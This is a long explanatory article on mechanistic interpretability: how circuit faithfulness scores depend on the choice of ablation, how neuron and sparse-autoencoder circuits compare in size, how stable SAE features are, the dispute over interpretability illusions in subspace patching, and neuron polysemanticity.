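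Word frequency did have a clear effect when they followed the prediction from layer to layer. They applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see when the model reached its final prediction. Depending on the model, this happened 61–72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78–90% for rare words. The delay remained in all five models with a more carefully calibrated version of the technique. They do not know what causes the delay, though MLPs in late layers contribute slightly more for rare words.

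## How much does a circuit's score depend on how the rest of the model is switched off?

To test whether a circuit is enough for a task, researchers keep its parts and ablate the rest of the model. The circuit's score can depend heavily on what they replace the ablated activations with.

Researchers call this score faithfulness. It measures how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. For IOI, Wang and colleagues calculated it as the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

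faithfulness = (circuit's mean logit difference / full model's mean logit difference) × 100%

A score of 100% means the circuit prefers the right name as strongly as the full model does, on average, and 0% means it has no preference. The published IOI circuit scored 87%, with an average logit difference of about 3.1 compared with the full model's 3.56.

### What replaces an activation?

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question about the circuit |
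|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Can it do the task if the other parts write nothing? |
| Mean | The part's average over a reference set of prompts | Can it do the task if the other parts write only their average output for such prompts? |
| Resampled | The part's value on another prompt | Can it do the task while the other parts respond to a different prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well can it do the task if the other parts write the most helpful fixed values? |

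Zero is the simplest replacement, but later parts of the network may respond to it as they would to a strong signal, rather than as an absence of information. A mean can also be a value that the head never produces. For example, if a head writes 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0. A value resampled from another prompt is one that the head does produce, but it brings in information about that prompt.

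The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify. Researchers also choose:

- the units, such as heads, neurons or learned features
- whether to ablate a whole part, a single edge, or a complete path from input to output
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to start from a clean prompt and destroy information, or from a corrupted prompt and restore it
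- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

A researcher can test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it, or by running the model on a corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's clean activations. These tests aren't equivalent, because in the second, clean information can travel from the circuit's heads to the output through components outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six design choices the same way.

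### Retesting the 87%

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. They replaced each head's output with its mean over prompts that use the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed details of the test:

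| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only when ablating heads |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit's definition | Consistently lower |
| Calculate the means over more prompts | Rises steadily with the number of prompts |
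| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than for prompts that name the recipient first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The higher score with edges is evidence against the circuit. Testing edges is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed, and a score well over 100% means that the proposed connections behave quite differently from the full model. On the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, testing edges lowered the score, so one can't correct for this choice by assuming that it always shifts scores in the same direction.

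Papers often mention the size of the reference set only in passing, so its effect is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues used around seven examples per template. A mean over so few prompts probably still reflects the particular names in them, which could push the model towards certain wrong answers. With more prompts, the influence of particular names averages out, so the published 87% may be partly due to the small sample.

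### Scores above 100% and below 0%

A circuit scores above 100% when its logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, is larger than the full model's. Suppose the circuit adds 4.5 to the logit difference and the rest of the model subtracts 1, for a total of 3.5. If the values that replace the rest of the model's outputs contribute nothing, the circuit scores 4.5 / 3.5, or 129%. If they subtract 5, the logit difference becomes −0.5, so the wrong name has the higher logit and the score is −14%.

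Scores for single prompts can be far more extreme, because the full model's logit difference is sometimes close to zero. If the model prefers the right name by only 0.01 and the circuit prefers it by 2, the score is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found several outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are weak evidence about the circuit, since they come from dividing by a tiny number. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which outliers can't explain.

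Because the score is a ratio, the order of averaging also matters. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's mean by the full model's mean, which here gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The ratio of the means is more stable, but it can make a circuit that is too weak on some prompts and too strong on others look nearly perfect.

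The two other circuits that Miller and colleagues retested were also sensitive to these choices. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. When they ablated edges, it gave the right answer far more often with mean values than with resampled ones. The other, which helps Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, scored 0% with resampled values and far more with mean values.

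The two ablations have different floors on this sports task. With every activation replaced by its mean, the model is right about 33% of the time, as if it were guessing among three sports. With every activation resampled from another prompt, it is never right, because that prompt is always about an athlete from a different sport. The researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not a complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute them.

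### What the ablation leaves intact

Miller and colleagues also make the stronger claim that "the ablation partly determines the task". A circuit only has to account for the information that the ablation removes, because any information left in place is still available to it.

The reference prompts about Gary, Nora and Naomi keep the sentence template and change only the names, so they all stop where a name should follow. A head that signals "a name comes next" has nearly the same output on all of them, and replacing that output with a mean or a resampled value hardly changes anything. Since the signal is still present, the circuit only needs the parts that determine which name comes next. Zero ablation removes the signal, so the circuit must also include the parts that produce it.

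The imaginary head A, which raised the logits of both names equally, is such a part. If the reference prompts all call for a name, the head's mean output still raises the logits of names, so the head can be left out of the circuit without losing this effect. If the reference set were random web pages, the head's mean output would no longer do this, and head A would have to be in the circuit for the model to give "Mary" a high probability.

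Miller and colleagues demonstrated the claim on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct algorithm was known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its edges only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge.

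Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three algorithms for finding circuits. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched with resampled values or approximations to them, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues made all three algorithms work on edges and compared the results with the edges needed under resampling. All three then recovered this circuit perfectly, both on this model and on a second compiled model.

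This shows that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation, at least in a toy model. The evidence for IOI is less direct. Miller and colleagues rescored a finished circuit without repeating the search that had produced it, so we can only conjecture that Wang and colleagues would have found a different algorithm with another ablation. Mahale repeated automated searches on IOI and found that the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts explained 78.8% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size.

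Some of the six choices are less open than others. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who propose a set of edges should test edges, and that those who specify token positions should test at those positions, because otherwise they test a different circuit from the one they proposed. But Miller and colleagues see no generally correct choice between zeros and means, because it depends on whether the circuit is supposed to explain why the model outputs a name at all.

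### Is there one best replacement value?

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that there is a principled choice. In their view, measuring a part's importance means asking how well the model could possibly do without it. They therefore replace the part's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the mean of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over prompts x

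M(x) is the full model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L is a loss, here the KL divergence between the two outputs. There is no formula for a*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Their argument rests on the difference between deletion, which removes information that later parts of the model need, and spoofing, which gives those parts false information. Suppose a model relies on a single part to tell two equally likely inputs apart, and normally gives the correct answer a probability of 1. If the part's information is deleted, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the part instead sends its value for the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Only the loss from deletion reflects how much the missing information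 was worth.

No ablation whose replacement value is independent of the prompt does less damage than replacing with a*. The expected loss of such an ablation is an average of the losses for the individual values it might take. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, and a* is by definition the value with the smallest loss. The proof covers zero, mean and independently resampled values. Since a* contains no information about the prompt either, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from these methods to spoofing.

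On IOI, that extra damage was large. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation raised the loss by only 11% as much as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. (Resampling here can take values from an entirely different sentence, so it differs from Miller and colleagues' resampling.) Optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as counterfactual ablation, which takes the value from the same sentence with different names. Its ranking of parts was also the closest to the counterfactual one, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

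Li and Janson then searched for the best circuits under each ablation method. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Small circuits can therefore account for much more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested, provided that well-chosen constants replace the outputs of the rest of the model.

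Li and Janson also point out that under optimal ablation, the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand is close to the best for its size. An optimised circuit of the same size has a loss only 29% lower, whereas under the other ablations, even smaller circuits have losses 84–85% lower. They take this as support for their method, since people who studied the task thoroughly had presumably found the important parts. But this reasoning depends on the circuit being right, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test. They also trained new constants for each circuit they scored, which may narrow the gap by helping weaker circuits more than strong ones.

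In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, researchers hid the subject with a trained constant instead of random noise. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Layers in the middle of the model had smaller effects than they did with noise. The effects were therefore more localized with the constant, but nobody knows their true locations, so this alone doesn't show that the result is more accurate.

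### Does minimising the loss remove the choice?

Optimal ablation determines which constant to use only after the researcher has chosen a loss, a set of prompts and which constants to train. The choice of loss can change the result. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's output with the full model's, but acknowledge that this loss and one based on the correct answers "may yield very different interpretability results". For example, a model might work out a nearly perfect answer and then add noise that neither helps nor harms on average. A circuit without the noise would be a satisfactory explanation if the loss uses correct answers, but not if it uses the full model's output.

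Under mild conditions, the mean used in mean ablation is the best constant to substitute for the part's value if the output changes linearly with that value and the loss is the squared distance from the original output. Choosing between mean ablation and Li and Janson's version is therefore partly a choice between losses.

The set of prompts matters for the reason Miller and colleagues gave. Constants trained on IOI sentences can still carry the signal that a name comes next, because that signal helps on every sentence. The resulting circuit again gets this information without having to compute it.

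The researcher must also decide how many constants to train. Li and Janson used separate constants for different token positions when they tested single parts, but one constant for all positions when they tested circuits. They decided against a separate constant for each edge, partly because so many adjustable values might add to what the model can compute.

They also concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup name movers on IOI give some reason to doubt this.

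### How later studies handle the choice

One response has been to standardise the test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fix the corrupted version of every prompt in advance. They also subtract a baseline from the score:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. This accounts for the different floors on the sports task, but the ablation now affects the score twice. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit 2.8. If ablating everything leaves a difference of 0, the circuit scores 80%. If it leaves −3.5, as it might when the corrupted prompts swap the two names, the same circuit scores 6.3 / 7, or 90%.

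The benchmark also uses two summary scores, because researchers disagree about what a score above 100% means. One rewards circuits for doing the task well, so exceeding 100% improves a circuit's result. The other penalises departures from the full model in either direction.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used a baseline of this kind to score four IOI circuits under three ablations. A score of 1 matches the full model:

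| How researchers found the circuit | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of edges from gradients | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from the full model under mean ablation and the closest under resampling. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues used resampled scores to choose the sizes of the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits.

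They also checked whether the circuits make the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a circuit can miss all of these errors and still have an excellent average score. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors. Under optimal ablation, it reproduced 10.0%, though it agreed with the model on almost every prompt the model got right. Minimising an average loss therefore doesn't ensure that a circuit explains the model's rare failures.

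Resampling raised the figure to 40.6%, but much of that increase seems to occur because the resampled circuit makes more mistakes in general. It chose the wrong name 28.7% of the time on correct prompts where the model was about equally unsure.

Researchers don't agree on which ablation is strictest. Resampling lowered the IOI circuit's score, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports choosing mean ablation because activation patching made good scores easier to get and led to less satisfying circuits. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found and tested with values from corrupted prompts could fail completely under mean ablation. On the Python documentation task, accuracy fell to zero in two models but was still 0.92 in a third.

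Some findings hold up when researchers repeat their analysis with different ablations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found with zero ablation that removing the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit often harms other tasks about as much as its own. Their conclusions still held with mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses IOI to test a method for finding backup heads. The method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, means, resampled values and random noise, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With each replacement, it did better than ranking heads by ablating them one at a time, which scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

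## Are computations sparser in neurons or in learned directions?

The size of a circuit depends on which units researchers count and how they ablate the rest of the model. A computation can look sparse (using few units) or spread out, depending on which axes researchers use to describe the model's activations. They have generally believed that neurons are a poor choice of axes, and have trained second networks to find better ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons do about as well as the learned axes if the comparison uses the right part of the MLP.

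### Two neurons and one direction

A layer with only two neurons might represent "plural" by setting both of them to 1. The activation is then (1, 1), which has two non-zero numbers. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that the first one points along (1, 1), the same activation becomes (1.41, 0), which has only one. A set of axes for describing a space is called a basis, and "plural" is sparser in the rotated basis.

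But if the model represents "past tense" with the first neuron alone, as (1, 0), describing it takes one nonzero number in the neuron basis and two in the rotated basis, 0.71 and −0.71. Which basis is sparser depends on the directions the model uses. If it uses both the first neuron's direction and a rotated axis to represent different concepts, no pair of perpendicular axes gives each concept its own axis.

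According to the superposition hypothesis, real models are in this position on a huge scale. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model could therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, activating one at strength 1 looks like activating the other at strength 0.1. This does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. Under this hypothesis, a typical neuron helps represent many concepts, and rotating the axes cannot give each concept its own axis because there are more concepts than axes.

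### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, researchers need a list of directions that is longer than the number of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list, called a dictionary, from a model's activations. Its encoder gives each direction a strength, and its decoder adds the directions up again:

strength of feature i = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ (strength of feature i) × dᵢ

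Here x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and the SAE learns wᵢ, bᵢ, b and dᵢ. In the original version, with each dᵢ scaled to length 1, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ (strengths)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. TopK SAEs, a common variant, drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features for each token. An SAE with both (1, 1) and (1, 0) in its dictionary could describe "plural" and "past tense" with one feature each.

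SAEs had already worked on small models, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model at the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and were trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to neuroscience, sarcasm and errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Changing a feature's strength changed the model's output in ways that fitted the feature's apparent meaning.

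Templeton and colleagues reported that about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. They also acknowledged that the dictionaries were incomplete and that there was no rigorous way to check that the features captured what the model computes.

### Why an MLP's neurons are special

The residual stream has no preferred axes, but inside an MLP the neuron axes are preferred because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, training can favour solutions that line up with individual neurons, though it doesn't have to.

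The MLP then multiplies its neuron activations by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on the separate coordinates of this output, so they have no special status. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's MLP has 14,336 neuron activations at every token position but only 4,096 output coordinates.

Earlier circuit studies found that neurons gave much larger circuits than SAEs did. Arora and colleagues point out that these studies compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP output, not the neurons' activations.

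### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues ran the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with a standard set of grammar tasks. Each prompt has a partner in which the number of one noun is different, so that the verb must change too:

| Task | Prompt | Correct verb | Verb for the partner prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like | likes |
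| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have | has |

For each task, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. The observable was the logit difference between the two verb forms. They measured faithfulness by mean-ablating everything outside the circuit, and also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. They plotted both scores against circuit size for MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and for public SAEs trained on the last three.

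Using MLP activations instead of the usual MLP outputs made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores. This closed most of the size gap with SAE circuits, but the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger.

The second change was to the scoring of units. Ablating each of hundreds of thousands of units in turn would take too long, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients:

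score = (change in the unit's activation between the two prompts) × (slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation)

The slope can vary a lot between the two activations. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages it over several points, here ten, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which calculates the slope only once. RelP treats certain quantities as constants during that calculation, including the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream. It also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two signals together, to avoid counting the product twice. For example, the slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, and 6 × 3 = 18, twice the actual value of 9.

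With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and about 100 were enough to control which verb form the model preferred. This closed the remaining gap. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream, so part of the earlier advantage of SAEs came from a scoring method that worked poorly for neurons. The first change still accounts for most of the improvement. RelP only selected the units, and all the final tests used the original model.

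The main pattern held when scoring units without partner prompts, and when replacing ablated units with zeros instead of means. In Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, MLP activations again gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs did, close in size to those from SAEs.

The SAEs had one advantage over neurons in this comparison. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, which leaves an error that neurons don't have, and the circuit could include that error as a single unit even though it may contain many different things.

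But the 200-neuron circuit is small only by neuron count. That count treats a neuron at two token positions as two units, and it leaves out the attention heads, which carry information from the noun to the verb. The connections are also far from sparse. When Arora and colleagues removed connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

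They also had the model name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a task other researchers had studied with learned features. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. Some neurons therefore have large and sensible effects, but the researchers chose the 23 by hand, so the results provide little evidence about the other 234. Some researchers argued in late 2026 that most neurons have a single interpretable function, but that is a separate question from whether circuits made of neurons are small.

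### What learned directions add

These results strongly support including MLP activations in future comparisons, especially since using them requires no extra training, but the results do not show that SAEs are redundant.

Neurons exist only inside MLPs, while much of what interests researchers is in the residual stream. On the agreement tasks, circuits built from the stream's coordinates were much larger than circuits built from SAE features. The features that Templeton and colleagues found in the stream combine information that the model may have computed with many neurons and attention heads over several layers. Someone checking whether a model is representing deception at some point in a text may learn more from one such feature than from a list of neurons.

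SAEs can also be trained on any activation without a chosen task, and their features come with examples of text that activates them. The circuit method starts from a chosen behaviour and finds the neurons that matter for it. Comparing circuit sizes tests only this second use.

### One model, many dictionaries

Two researchers can train SAEs on the same model and get different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) concluded that SAEs do not find a single correct list of features that is complete and in which no feature is a combination of others.

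They tested for missing features by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. If adding a feature from a larger SAE improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, the smaller one had been missing information. If it made them worse, the smaller one already had that information, and the added feature duplicated it. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding features without a close match tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstructions.

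Sparsity alone is not good evidence that researchers have found the units a model uses, and making the dictionary larger doesn't help, because larger dictionaries also contain more features for combinations of concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The training objective rewards the second dictionary for being sparser, even though "blue square" is not a basic concept in this model. A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible input would be as sparse as possible but would explain nothing.

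To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For grammar circuits in Gemma 2 2B, however, Arora and colleagues found no significant difference between SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

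Features can differ even between dictionaries of the same size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order but different random starting values (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction within about 45 degrees of it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

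Removing the stable features harmed the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although stable features were active only about two and a half times as often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. This is good news for SAEs because the features that matter most are also the most likely to turn up again. As a check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features were stable, even though an automatic method found plausible descriptions for many of them. Stability is therefore a useful test, and plausible descriptions cannot replace it.

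The unstable features were not simply noise. If several concepts lie in one plane, two SAEs might describe that plane with pairs of directions that don't match, just as two maps of a town can have grids at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 that shared a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, and the 20 about a quarter of the time.

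In GPT-2, the unstable features from one SAE likewise covered much the same subspace as those from another. Hu and colleagues cite this as a case where an explanation may be stable at one level and change at a lower one. But by the measure that Gerasimov and colleagues used, the subspace has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole residual stream, or roughly 450 to 500, which makes it much less specific than a shared plane. They also say the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

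Instability also depends on the type of SAE. With the original type, which penalises the total strength of the features, only 0.3% of features were unstable and 81% were stable. However, its reconstruction was less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the main TopK SAEs. Allowing more active features in TopK SAEs improved the reconstruction but made more features unstable. Researchers who report that a feature is stable should therefore also report the type of SAE and its settings.

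### Can patching create the direction it finds?

Researchers can also learn a direction by training it to have a particular effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction such that copying the activation along it, from one prompt to another, changes the model's answer in the intended way. The rest of the activation stays as it was. For an activation h, a source activation h′ and a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

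h + (h′ · v − h · v) v

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that such a patch can work even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output.

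Suppose the input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch turns that difference into activity in the dormant unit. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that this direction carries the signal.

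They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find directions for the order of the two names, which the model uses to decide which name to copy. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to be unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream just after it. An MLP in this model has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output.

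| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average. The MLP direction had a sizeable effect, but most of it disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did not help the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, had almost as large an effect (127.5%) when they kept only the part that the name mover heads can read.

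Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a direction the model really uses can also have a disconnected part, because a model's activations need not avoid the disconnected dimensions. In the toy network, they split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone brings the output to only 1.8 instead of 5, so even the direction that carries the signal appears to fail the test.

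This calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the output is 5 and the direction passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because both directions have the same remainder after rescaling, so the test doesn't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, since rotating the hidden units can make the two directions swap roles. The argument therefore has to rest on real models, where the output has many more dimensions and the test can give different results for different directions.

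For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues object to using the logit difference as the measure. They reproduced the main pattern, with the patch changing about 4% of answers for the MLP direction and 70% for the residual-stream direction. In their view, 4% means that DAS found nothing in the MLP, so there is no illusion to explain. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a part that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone, since three such parts together could.

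Both figures are correct. Removing 46.7% of an average logit difference of about 3.5 leaves about 1.9, so the right name usually still has the higher logit. The 4.2% figure is relevant to whether the direction controls the answer, while the 46.7% figure is relevant to whether patching the direction affects the logit difference at all. That effect needs an explanation.

The best evidence for calling it an illusion comes from another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Such a patch can therefore succeed without revealing much about what the MLP learned in training. They concede that the original MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that this happens in every MLP where such a direction can be found.

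Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of landmarks may do only that, so Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. This criticism does not apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries all information passing between layers at a given position, and checking any direction with experiments that measure more than the final answer. In a follow-up, they confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction they had found.

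## Does a neuron have one job or many?

Arora and colleagues found that a circuit made of neurons can be small, but nobody may be able to describe the neurons in it. Researchers long thought that such neurons were the norm. They called neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, and usually explained this by superposition. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reported that most neurons are fairly easy to describe. They counted several different things, which also differ from what earlier researchers had counted when they concluded that neurons were hard to describe.

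### Selective neurons and unreadable ones

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that are easiest to label are also the ones a network relies on most. They used image classifiers and measured how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

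Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the other classes. A neuron that is active only for cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. The researchers then switched neurons off and measured how far accuracy fell. Removing selective neurons hurt accuracy no more than removing unselective ones, so studying only the neurons with obvious labels would have missed much of what the networks' accuracy depended on.

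Two results from 2023 discouraged the study of neurons in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) rated the neurons of a one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL and then predict, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. A neuron scored well if the predictions matched its real activations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) puts the share of interpretable neurons in that project at about 1.7%, by its most generous measure.

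Both figures depend on the description as well as the neuron. A neuron can score badly because it has no consistent job, or because it has one that the person or model describing it did not identify.

### Nine poles out of ten

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In the essay, published in October 2026, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job.

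The word "pole" matters here. Many current models use a type of neuron called SwiGLU, whose activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that the MLP reads, and g and u are the neuron's learned vectors. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z), which is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The first factor therefore works like a gate. The second can be positive or negative, so an open gate allows strong activations of either sign. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. These two signs are the neuron's two poles. In GPT-2, by contrast, activations barely go below zero, so there is little reason to count the signs separately.

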